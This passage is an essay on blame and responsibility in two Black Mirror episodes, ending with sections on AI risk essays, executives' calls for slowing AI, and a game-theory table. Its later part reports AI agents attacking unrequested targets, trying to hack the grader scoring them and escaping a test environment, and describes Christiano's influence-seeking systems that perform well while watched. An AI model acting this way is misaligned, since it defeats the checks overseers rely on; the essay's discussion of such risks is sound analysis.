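Li can't easily defend using the tool by citing the risk of an attack, because he rejected the theory that made one likely. His only reason to expect a massacre was Parke's argument that the people on the list were the real targets, which also implied that the hard drive was probably bait. If he thought she might be right, he had a strong reason not to trust the tool. Otherwise, he was risking everyone on the list to save Pickering.

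Li also had more than two options. Sjoberg could have tried to find out what the software did before running it on every hive in the country, or tested it on one hive if the software allowed that. The list identified people's phones, so the phone companies might have been able to warn those people to get indoors, block the vents and leave the phone somewhere else. Most of this would have taken longer than the few minutes Pickering had left. Li was under pressure to save Pickering, a senior member of the government, and knew the people on the list only as numbers in a file.

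### Knight Capital and the cut cable

Staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital made a similar mistake, though no saboteur had deceived them. On 1 August 2012, the firm's software began making share trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, traced the cause in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had written new code for the system that sent orders to exchanges, to replace a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened, that server started running the old function, which no longer tracked how many shares it had traded and so never stopped. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million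 trades.

Knight's staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly. This was sensible if the new code was the problem, but it triggered the old function on those servers too, and the losses grew faster.

Like Li, they used a remedy without knowing what it would do. They had a much better excuse for hurrying, because every minute of investigation cost another $10 million. But a firm in that position also needs a crude way to stop everything, and the SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting the system when it malfunctioned. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges.

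A shutdown worked at T-Mobile. Salt Typhoon got into the company's network in 2024, and its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity. When they found the compromised system, the head of cybersecurity, Jeff Simon, went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, with three colleagues and cut the system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). T-Mobile largely avoided the wider breach that other companies suffered.

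Simon's team knew which machine to disconnect, could do without it, and didn't have to rely on software that the hackers might have altered. Li, however, relied entirely on software from the hacker.

The ADIs fly freely and build their own hives, so nobody could have stopped them by cutting a cable. Soldiers in the episode try blowing up a hive instead, and Novák notes that the drones kill them. Granular could have made each drone land unless it regularly received a signal from a transmitter on the ground. Switching off the transmitters would then have grounded the fleet without a command. Drones would sometimes have landed unnecessarily, when a transmitter broke down or a hill blocked the signal, and some flowers would have gone unpollinated. The mechanism would also have had to be built into the hardware, because Scholes could have deleted it from the software.

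## Who is responsible when nobody meant the harm

Li pressed the button that set off the massacre, but Sjoberg had built the drones, officials had demanded the cameras and hundreds of thousands of people had posted the hashtag. Apart from Scholes, nearly all of them could say they had played only a small part and never meant anyone to die. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the *problem of many hands*. When many people contribute to an outcome in different ways, it is hard to say who is responsible.

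Thompson was writing about government officials and did not think the problem excused them. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), a later version of the argument, applies two tests. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

### The people who used the hashtag

Thompson rejects the common excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because if it clears one person, it clears the next, until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other act sufficient to produce the outcome. By this test, the post by Liza Bahar, the teacher, is a cause of Powers's death. The Game of Consequences has no minimum vote, so her post alone would have been enough to kill Powers if nobody else had posted.

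That doesn't make Bahar blameworthy, because ignorance is a good excuse unless it is deliberate or negligent, and hers was neither. But people who play after the news breaks can't claim ignorance.

Thompson's officials also have jobs that determine what each of them is supposed to prevent, but nobody playing the game had the job of watching the count. So his theory applies better to Smithereen's engagement department, or to Granular and its government funders, than to a crowd.

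*Collective Responsibility*, by the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1968), discusses many kinds of groups but starts with the ordinary case of one person. That person is responsible for a harm only if they contributed to it, they were at fault, and the fault itself led to the harm. The last condition weakens the case against Bahar. She was at fault for being nasty about Powers, but Scholes counted mentions, so an affectionate joke would have counted just as much.

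Two of Feinberg's examples help in judging the later players' responsibility. In one, a thousand good swimmers on a beach hear a man calling for help, nobody moves, and he drowns. Feinberg blames all of them, since any of them could have saved him. In the other, the outlaw Jesse James robs a train carriage full of passengers. They could have overpowered him together, though he might have shot one or two first. Feinberg doesn't blame any single passenger for failing to be a hero, but he thinks the group was at fault for being unable to resist.

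The people who keep playing after the news breaks have less power than the swimmers. One swimmer could have saved the drowning man, but one player who stops can't save the person at the top of the list. The players also have a much worse excuse than the passengers, because a player who stops posting risks nothing, while a passenger who stands up to an armed robber may get shot.

If blame were divided equally, people could make themselves less guilty by joining a bigger mob. Each of the 63 people who named Powers would bear about 1.6% of the blame, and each of the 880 who named Meades about 0.11%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes how the philosopher Michael Zimmerman avoids this result. If several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a car, he holds each of them fully responsible, however many are pushing. Feinberg would look at what each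 person contributed, which seems fairer to someone who posted once, since others spent all day urging people to join in. Neither philosopher has to treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided.

Scholes kills everyone who used the hashtag, including people who were only asking about it. Feinberg was willing to defend something a little like collective punishment in medieval England, where neighbours answered for each other's crimes. There were no professional police, and the villagers knew the rule in advance, knew each other well and could restrain each other. People whose only connection is a hashtag meet none of these conditions.

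### Whether the machines leave a gap

Bauer and Sjoberg might instead argue in their defence that their machines did things no human could have predicted. Matthias made the best-known argument of this kind in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. Normally the operator is responsible for what a machine does, but if the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

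A machine that keeps learning while in use makes it harder to say who is responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for what it did.

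Scholes knew exactly what he was doing when he commanded Sjoberg's drones to kill people, so the deaths are not an example, even though the drones find their own way from flower to flower. Sjoberg has to answer for how easily Scholes could take command, but that has little to do with machine learning. Matthias adds in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a machine without properly advertising its dangers. Granular and the government kept the drones' most dangerous feature secret.

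Bauer has a slightly better claim, since a feed that learns from its users can surprise the people who built it. But an app doesn't need to learn anything to tell Chris that someone liked his comment. Somebody at Smithereen decided it should send those notifications, and Bauer himself says the engagement department works towards targets.

Matthias and Thompson also disagree about how much a person has to foresee. Matthias says that knowing 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly is no use, because it doesn't rule out a particular error. Thompson thinks an executive only needs to have known that mistakes of that *kind* were probable. Thompson's standard is better for a company with millions of users. Anyone at Smithereen could have predicted that some drivers would look down at their phones, even though nobody there could have known that Chris would do it on that road.

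Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling businesses such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

### Early control and late knowledge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma that could excuse both companies. He wrote that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

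Each company has only half of this excuse. Smithereen's founders may not have known what their network would do to people, but software is easy to change even after release. Twitter altered its retweet button and changed it back within about two months. Smithereen's owners could also make changes quickly, though they would lose revenue.

Replacing Granular's drones would take years, a clear case of lock-in. But the company's engineers and the government could have seen the danger early, because they knew about the facial recognition from the start.

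Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct later, rather than better forecasting. He also wanted several technologies to choose from, so that no country relied on just one. According to Genus and Stirling, this favours many small units over a few very large ones. Granular's bees are tiny, but because they share one design, they count as a single very large unit. Separate fleets from competing makers would have been harder for Scholes to seize and easier for the government to ground.

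Genus and Stirling add that people who know little about a new technology may still know about similar decisions. Bauer compares Smithereen to a Las Vegas casino, and casinos existed long before social networks.

### Six people and four questions

Feinberg suggests judging each person's part in a joint wrong by factors such as initiative, authority and share of the profits. Combining these with Thompson's tests gives four questions. In the table, "the harm" means the car crash for Bauer and Chris, and the killings for everyone else.

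| | Did they intend the harm? | Could they foresee it? | Could they have stopped it? | Did they gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | No | Yes, as a kind of accident | He could have made it less likely | Yes, from the engagement |
| Sjoberg | No | Yes, as a risk | While designing the drones, but not after the hijacking | He got his project funded |
| Li | No | Yes, Parke warned him | Perhaps, by waiting | No, though he hoped to save a minister |
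| Scholes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No money, but he got his revenge |
| Chris | No | Yes | Perhaps, by ignoring the phone | No |
| One hashtag user | Usually not | Only after the news broke | Almost certainly not alone | A few likes at most |

Scholes is by far the guiltiest, and the others' carelessness doesn't lessen his guilt. Li pressed the button, but Scholes tricked him into it, and someone who tricks another person into killing is still a killer. The hashtag could do little more than hurt people's feelings until Scholes attached a weapon to it, so he can't excuse himself by saying that the public chose his victims.

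Sjoberg could say that he had no choice, because without surveillance there would have been no money for the bees. Thompson thinks officials who say this usually mean that they disliked their options. He borrows Aristotle's example of a captain who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain didn't choose the storm, but he still decides what to do about it. Thompson argues similarly that regulators of oil drilling may have had to permit risky deep-water wells but could have insisted on more spending on safety. Sjoberg could likewise have accepted the cameras and set conditions.

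### What Bauer should have known

The entry most open to dispute is whether Bauer could foresee the crash. In 2018 he tells Chris about the engagement department's targets, but the crash happened in about 2015, and viewers never learn when he found out about the targets.

If Bauer already knew in 2015 that his staff were working to make people pick up their phones more often, his ignorance was not innocent. Britain had banned drivers from using hand-held phones in 2003 because it was dangerous. He could have foreseen that some of his users would be driving, even without imagining Chris in particular.

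He has a better defence if he found out later, but not a very good one. A chief executive is supposed to know what his most important department is trying to do. Unless his staff hid the targets from him, and nothing suggests that they did, he was negligent not to ask. His profits make this seem worse because they gave him a reason not to look too closely. They don't prove that he knew, since an ordinary shareholder also profited.

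Ignorance can excuse him only until he finds out. From then on he is knowingly leaving the targets in place, and he can't claim ignorance when the next driver looks down at a phone.

### Whether "it got away from me" is an excuse

Shoshana Zuboff, who taught at Harvard Business School, makes the strongest case against Bauer. In a sentence Novák quotes from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), she argues that companies such as Google and Facebook want people to think the technology makes their practices inevitable. She calls those practices "meticulously calculated and lavishly funded means" of making money.

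Bauer's confession fits this description closely. Somebody hired the people in his engagement department, and somebody approved their targets. A social network doesn't need such a department to function, though it may need one to grow as fast as investors want. Bauer may sincerely believe that Smithereen got away from him, but that belief is also very convenient for him.

Zuboff's theory also offers him a defence. She describes surveillance capitalism as an entire economic order, which one founder can't abolish. Advertisers will still pay for attention, and rivals will still sell it. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) counted competition among the reasons a mature technology is hard to change. Investors can also push a founder towards growth, as they did with Dorsey.

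This is a good reason not to expect Bauer to fix the whole industry, but it doesn't justify doing nothing at Smithereen, where he could have made small changes such as silencing notifications for drivers. He could also have told the public how the engagement department worked, but as far as viewers know, he first admits it to a man threatening to shoot his intern.

### Why Chris blames himself and Bauer

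Chris blames Bauer for making Smithereen so hard to put down and blames himself for looking at it. He can consistently blame both, because one man's guilt doesn't reduce the other's.

Chris has kept his own guilt secret. The Against Professional Philosophy blog post *Smithereens* points out that because the other driver was drunk, Chris never had to admit that the accident was his fault. For three years nobody has accused him, so nobody has been able to forgive him. Perhaps this is why he goes to so much trouble to confess to Bauer, who can't simply tell him that the phone had nothing to do with it.

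Feinberg gives an example close to the crash. A man drinks at a party, drives home at his usual speed and hits a pedestrian. Plenty of other guests do the same and get home safely. Only the unlucky driver is guilty of an injury, but Feinberg says it doesn't follow that he is more guilty than the others. Chris is in the same position as everyone who has glanced at a phone while driving, except that two people died. If the drunk driver in the other car would have hit him anyway, Chris is responsible for the glance but not for the deaths. He would probably still feel terrible about them. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret" and thought it reasonable even in a driver who had done nothing wrong.

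Critics disagree about how much Chris is to blame. The blogger writes that he should have been looking at the road, but calls it naive to think people just need to be more careful. The deeper problem, in the blogger's view, is that phones stop people from being present to each other. Goh goes further and questions the habit of blaming individuals at all. He draws on a media theory in which actions come out of encounters between people and things, and he treats Chris's absorption in his phone as a second "intoxication" in the crash, alongside the other driver's.

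Goh is right that Chris did not invent the habit that made him look down. But people designed the app, and they can redesign it. Goh notices a similar problem when he admits that people designed the title sequence in which *Black Mirror* seems to take itself apart. Blaming only the medium excuses Bauer as well as Chris, and leaves nobody with a duty to change the notifications.

The kidnapping is different because Chris planned it. Feinberg notes that the law often makes employers pay for harm done by their employees. Chris does the reverse by threatening to kill an intern in his first week at the company for what it did years earlier.

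### Who has to repair the damage

People can owe something for a harm without being guilty of it. Feinberg says that one person can be liable for what another did, but that guilt can't be passed on. Hannah Arendt agreed with him on this in *Collective Responsibility* (1987), a reply to his paper.

The law already works this way for dangerous activities. Feinberg notes that people who use explosives or keep wild animals must compensate anyone they accidentally hurt, however careful they were. Releasing millions of flying robots that build more of themselves surely belongs in the same category. Granular would then owe money to the victims' families even if Sjoberg had made no mistakes.

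The philosopher Erin Kelly argues in *Reparative Justice* that duties of repair can rest on a weaker kind of fault than criminal punishment requires, provided they are less burdensome than punishment. That seems right for Bahar. She is not a murderer, but she could reasonably apologise to Powers's husband for the cake and the post. Bauer makes one repair of this kind when he gets Hayley the password, but he could do more by changing Smithereen.

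Thompson thinks organisations should make specific people responsible for finding and fixing flaws in how they are set up, so that everyone knows whom to blame if those people fail to do it. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is difficult because the people who know it best usually have friends there. At Smithereen, the job could go to someone outside the engagement department who has the power to stop its tests.

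Thompson also warns against inquiries that look only to the future. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 announced that it did not aim to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the politics but thinks this choice made the report a worse guide for future officials. The inquiry that questions Parke could make the same mistake by recommending better security for drones and passing over Li's decision to ignore her, which would teach the next official in his position very little.

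### Whether Bauer should resign

Resigning can be a small sacrifice for a rich man, even if it looks like accepting blame. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned in September 2015 after regulators exposed the company's cheating on emissions tests. Quartz's *When a company does something wrong* notes that he accepted responsibility while denying wrongdoing. Thompson makes a similar complaint about officials who "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences. Winterkorn's resignation also didn't settle what he owed Volkswagen, and in 2021 he agreed to pay the company about €11 million in compensation.

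Bauer has decent reasons to resign. Nobody has to keep doing a job he thinks is harmful. If his board really does block every reform, he lends it his reputation by staying, and he could do some good by leaving and explaining publicly what it refused to do.

Nobody at Smithereen can refuse a change that Billy Bauer hasn't proposed. If he leaves without trying, he gives up his power to repair Smithereen and keeps the money he made from it. Before he resigns, he could order the engagement department to drop its targets and see whether anyone stops him.

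## Stories without a villainous creator, and what they say about AI

A viewer can conclude that Bauer had several ways to repair Smithereen and still find it hard to be angry with him, mostly because of how Brooker and Hawes present him.

### How the stories protect their creators

For most of "Smithereens", Bauer is only a name. Chris demands to speak to him, nobody will put the call through, and Bauer's company knows more about the kidnapper than the police do. This suggests a powerful man with something to hide. The A.V. Club's *Black Mirror steers into a skid, with mixed results* describes the crisis spreading from the local police to the media, then to Smithereen's executives and the FBI, and finally to Bauer. When he appears, according to The Outline's *Topher Grace should only play villains*, he is sitting shirtless on the floor of a glass cube in the desert. He hears about the kidnapping,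 stares into the distance and swears.

Before Bauer takes the call, Smithereen's staff have done the unpleasant things, listening in on the car and trying to keep him off the phone. He overrules them, breaks down during the call and offers to help, so he looks kinder than his company. If the episode had opened in 2015 with Bauer admiring a chart of rising engagement, the same phone call would make a very different impression.

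The Outline still sees Bauer as a villain. Its review argues that very few people are evil for its own sake, and that most have convinced themselves they are right or are too absorbed in their work to see what it does. It notes that Bauer sighs after the call and goes back to meditating, as if feeling bad had been enough. The A.V. Club missed this criticism in the episode and thought a well-meaning founder in over his head was "a little too gentle in this day and age". The Outline's reading fits the plot better, since Bauer gets his way all evening and never mentions a reform he has tried.

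Sjoberg benefits from a convention of detective stories, in which the expert who explains the murder weapon is usually on the investigators' side. He identifies the drone, watches for intruders and phones Coulson to warn her. Brooker reveals the facial recognition only after Clara Meades is dead, by which time viewers have spent much of the investigation thinking of Sjoberg as a helper. Li then makes most of the arguments in defence of the surveillance.

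The public inquiry also directs attention away from individual wickedness. Inquiries exist to find out how institutions failed, so from the first scene viewers expect mistakes and ignored warnings, and Parke's evidence includes plenty of both. But the story ends abroad with Coulson on Scholes's trail, so what began as an examination of officials becomes a manhunt.

### Scholes in place of an accident

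Scholes, who helped build the drones in "Hated in the Nation", has a manifesto, a timetable and a trap for the police. So the episode does have a villain among the drones' creators, though he kills by hacking into the drone system from outside.

Brooker could have written the massacre without Scholes. The government might have used its secret facial recognition to look for dangerous people and identified the wrong ones. Or Granular might have sent every hive a faulty update, much as Knight Capital put faulty software into its trading system. Parke would then have had to explain to the inquiry how a group of fairly decent people killed 387,036 others. With Scholes at large, viewers can more easily think that catching him would solve the problem.

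Valentine (2016), in *Black Mirror Has a Bleak View of Technology, Humanity…and Its Audience*, thought the best of the episode lay outside its social media plot, which she considered a muddle that invites viewers to condemn the killer for passing judgement and then to condemn everyone online as well. She was more disturbed by how far nature had come to rely on technology, and by how readily the government exploited a politically neutral technology. She wrote that the real horror for viewers is recognising their own powerlessness against a state that routinely does this.

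Scholes does serve a purpose in the story, however, because a security weakness can go unnoticed for years until somebody exploits it. The people who tapped phones in Greece acted as deliberately as he does. Without an attacker, the story would illustrate accidents better but security less well. But Scholes is so patient and skilled that the ordinary failures around him look minor, although he could have done very little without them.

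### Whether "Smithereens" is too thin

"Smithereens" has no equivalent of Scholes, and several reviewers found it lacking. The A.V. Club's reviewer had always wanted to argue with the writer Daniel Mallory Ortberg's joke that *Black Mirror* is "what if phones but too much", until this episode seemed to prove it right. Den of Geek, in a review headed "a moralising thriller", complained of a "callow conclusion" and asked whether it was a bit late to tell this audience that people look at their phones too much. Inverse called the message "clear, if obvious".

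Inverse also wrote that real founders would never say what Bauer says, at least until long after they retired. Jack Dorsey came fairly close to doing so in 2022, a year after he left Twitter.

Some of the disappointment with "Smithereens" comes from its lack of a villain. After an hour of mystery, viewers expect a secret, but they get a man who glanced at his phone and a founder who is sorry. Real accidents often have equally dull causes. But Brooker could have kept the dull cause and been more specific about the company. Bauer mentions a department with targets, but viewers never meet anyone who works there or learn who approved the targets. Those details would have been less familiar than a speech about people staring at screens.

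The best defence of the episode appears in the same A.V. Club review. The reviewer suggests that phones may not be to blame, and that Chris, Hayley and Bauer are all desperate for *something* to blame. Chris could have been fiddling with the radio or looking the wrong way. The police marksmen, who have no app to distract them, shoot because they misunderstand what is happening in the car. This reading fits Brooker and Jones's decision not to explain the suicide of Hayley's daughter. It fits Bauer's speech less well, because he describes how his company made the product hard to put down, and real companies do much of what he describes. The reviewer is also unsure, and thinks that if Brooker meant this, it "needed to be louder".

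Den of Geek preferred the closing credits, in which strangers read the news about Chris and keep scrolling. The strangers aren't cruel, and no one explains what the scenes mean.

### The charge against science fiction

People who worry about AI have long complained that films teach audiences to look for the wrong danger. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in a 2015 Reddit Q&A that the real risk was competence, not malice. He compared humanity to ants living where engineers want to build a hydroelectric dam. The engineers don't hate ants, but they flood the anthill anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had already objected in 2007 to treating films as evidence at all. A screenwriter chooses events because they hold an audience, so a film can't show that those events are likely. The objection applies to Brooker's episodes as much as to *The Terminator*.

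*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) mentions the usual menacing machines, such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, and Skynet, the defence system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. It also mentions helpful machines, such as Data in *Star Trek*, and notes that earlier claims that menacing machines overshadow friendly ones did not rest on systematic analysis.

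Other critics object more to the absence of people than to the evil machine. In 2017, the ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio gave the name "sociotechnical blindness" to talking about AI as though it acted by itself and overlooking everyone who decides what to build and how to use it. On their podcast *Prosthetic Gods*, James Hughes and Nir Eisikovits similarly complain that technology is the villain of almost every *Black Mirror* episode, while legislatures, regulators and people organising together rarely appear, so the only moral left is individual failure. The novelist Cory Doctorow says in *Cory Doctorow thinks tech executives' story about AI is not an inevitability* (2026) that good science fiction examines whom the gadgets do things *for* and whom they do things *to*.

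Neither episode relies on an evil machine, and both do reasonably well on Doctorow's test. Smithereen's engagement department works for the company and on its users, while the drones serve the public and, secretly, the security services. The complaint about regulators is harder to answer. The only officials in "Smithereens" are police officers and FBI agents. In "Hated in the Nation" the government is one of the culprits, and the inquiry meets after the victims have died. Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps because American states sued it, and neither episode has a character who might have tried a lawsuit.

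The Guardian's *Black Mirror’s pessimism porn won’t lead us to a better future* (2025) called for new allegories that favour building things over obstructing them. But a story in which somebody repairs a platform or a drone in time could also leave out the regulators.

### Harm that nobody intends

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published an influential essay called "What failure looks like" in March 2019, less than three months before "Smithereens" came out. He opened by rejecting the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

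The first half of the essay is about measurement. Machine learning is good at improving whatever people can measure, and it is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded someone than whether it has helped them find out the truth. It is likewise easier to reduce *reported* crime than crime. Christiano describes a gradual decline:

1. The measures track what people want fairly well at first, so companies and governments rely on these systems and life improves.
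2. The systems get better at raising the measures in ways that no longer help anyone.
3. People notice the worst cases and add new measures, which fail later in ways that are harder to see.
4. Human reasoning eventually can't compete with systems trained to manipulate people, and society loses the ability to change course.

Nobody in Christiano's story wants the result, and no machine rebels. Smithereen has reached roughly the second step. The company has a department that works to raise engagement, which once had something to do with whether people enjoyed the site, and Bauer no longer likes the results. But human employees still choose the tests, and Bauer can still describe the problem in plain words. Christiano feared a society in which even people in Bauer's position could no longer see clearly what had gone wrong.

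In the second half, he considered systems that seek influence. Training rewards whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence for its own purposes might perform very well while people were watching. Many such systems could then stop cooperating at once, perhaps during a war or after a cyberattack. When Li presses the button, the drones shut down, then restart and kill people. From the outside this looks like the same kind of failure, but the drones are only carrying out Scholes's plan.

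*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes how people could lose control without influence-seeking machines. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over most of this work, that reason weakens. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less responsive to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. Each step could make sense to whoever took it. The changes could also reinforce one another, for example if companies used their growing wealth to change the law.

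Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people with clever and obedient AI advisers might see this coming and still fail to stop it, because a company or country that hands more decisions to AI could outcompete one that holds back. Bauer faces the same problem with rivals in "Smithereens", on a much smaller scale.

Smithereen is a limited comparison because the company depends on its users. If they all deleted the app, as Chris did, it would go out of business. In the worst outcome that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, institutions no longer depend on ordinary people, so people would gain nothing by walking away. The drones in "Hated in the Nation" are a closer comparison, because the country relies on a system that its citizens had no chance to refuse and can't replace.

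Neither fictional system has goals of its own. Smithereen's software raises numbers that the staff chose, and the drones kill the people Scholes selects. In July 2026, by contrast, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them.

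Trying to hack a grader could be an extreme case of chasing a measure, which the first half of Christiano's essay describes, and it doesn't prove that the agents had any goal beyond a good score. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. But nobody ordered the attack, whereas the swarm in Brooker's "Hated in the Nation" kills people only because a murderer directs it.

### Executives who fear their own products

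Amodei wrote that essay to argue for slowing down, and other heads of AI companies now make public statements that sound a little like Bauer's confession. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

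They said their company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They also argued that the rules have to apply to every company, because otherwise cautious ones will fall behind.

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the same day. In September he had divided the work into steps that Anthropic could take alone, such as giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and steps that needed other companies or governments. In the new essay he called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits will be great, and he believes people can build it safely. He also thinks a careful company in the lead can get others to follow its example. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them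 to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Unlike Bauer, these executives don't claim to be powerless. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. The executives are also warning the public about disasters that haven't happened, while Bauer admits to existing harm in a private call with a man holding a gun. Landymore responded to Altman's concern with sarcasm ("If only there was someone who could do something about it"), implying that Altman could act on it himself.

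In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the executives as sharing a fear that no company could risk acting on alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way to slow development.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, no matter what the other does. Whether AI companies are in one depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, and on whether one company reduces the danger by slowing down alone. As an invented example, suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100. They split it if they do the same thing, and a company that races alone wins it all. If there is a catastrophe, the prize is destroyed and each company loses another 1,000. The probability of catastrophe is 25% if both race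 and 5% if both slow down. If only one races, it might be 15%, or it might still be 25% because one racer creates just as much danger as two.

| This company | The other company | Expected value if slowing alone cuts the risk to 15% | Expected value if the risk stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | −212.5 | −212.5 |
| Slows | Races | −150 | −250 |
| Races | Slows | −65 | −175 |
| Slows | Slows | −2.5 | −2.5 |

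If a company can reduce the risk by slowing down alone, it should do so regardless of what its rival does. If it can't, it should do what its rival does, and both would gladly slow down if each could be sure the other would too. This becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the executives care much less about catastrophe. If they count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, racing is better in every case.

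An executive who sincerely fears extinction has a good argument for an agreement that outsiders can check, which is what Altman and Amodei say they want. But that executive can justify refusing to slow down alone only by arguing that slowing down would do little good, or even some harm. Amodei comes close to arguing that it would do harm, since he thinks Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by competing in it.

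Amodei's critics think he could do much more alone. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If AI companies are six generations of models away from losing control, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, but won't adopt it unless his competitors do too. Häggström replies that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally.

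Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes the worry about China more seriously. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, American companies could resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks a slowdown at home would not be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years and America's lead is much shorter.

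Others question the executives' motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse or redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI saw real improvements in OpenAI's policy ideas. But Calvin also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for rules the industry likes and whose biggest donor is Brockman. This doesn't prove that Brockman's warning in November was insincere, but it is a good reason to judge him by the laws he supports once they are drafted.

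Four nonprofit groups are also using AI companies' warnings as evidence against them. On 12 November the groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups cite the companies' statements that AI could someday destroy humanity. Amodei, for example, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at one in four. The groups accuse the companies of breaking a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with people's computer systems. They write that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

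That is close to Zuboff's complaint about Google and Facebook, and would also apply to Bauer. An executive who has warned of a disaster can't plead ignorance if it happens. But if courts punish companies mainly for admitting dangers, executives will learn to keep quiet, as Bauer did for years. Judges could avoid this by considering what each company did about the danger it described.

### Whether such stories change anyone's mind

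People who hear warnings from executives have already seen many films about dangerous machines, and researchers have tried to measure how such fiction affects its audience. The closest experiment used a different episode of *Black Mirror*, "White Christmas", in which a digital copy of a woman's mind has to run her house. For *Empathetic Concern and Attitudes towards Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Andrew Brandt showed clips from the episode to 102 American students. Some students saw only the copy learning what it is. Others also saw it go through weeks of sensory deprivation meant to make it obey its owner, and a last group saw all of this and the copy at work.

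Students who watched all three parts felt more concern for the copy than those who watched only the first. Their general views about conscious AI, such as whether humanity would be better off with it, did not differ. Every student watched the first part, so the experiment can't show whether it had already changed everyone's views. Brandt dropped 67 of the original 169 participants because their answers were incomplete.

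Brewer and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel of Americans more than once in 2020. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI, possibly because the coverage more often described progress than disaster. Watching science fiction did not make the same difference by itself. Its relationship with support for AI depended on people's other habits, such as following the news and talking about technology.

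Fiction about conspiracies also seems less persuasive than one might fear. In one experiment in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, people watched the last eight minutes of an episode of *The X-Files*. Some gave their opinion of its conspiracy theories before watching and the rest afterwards. Those asked afterwards were no more inclined to believe the theories than those asked before.

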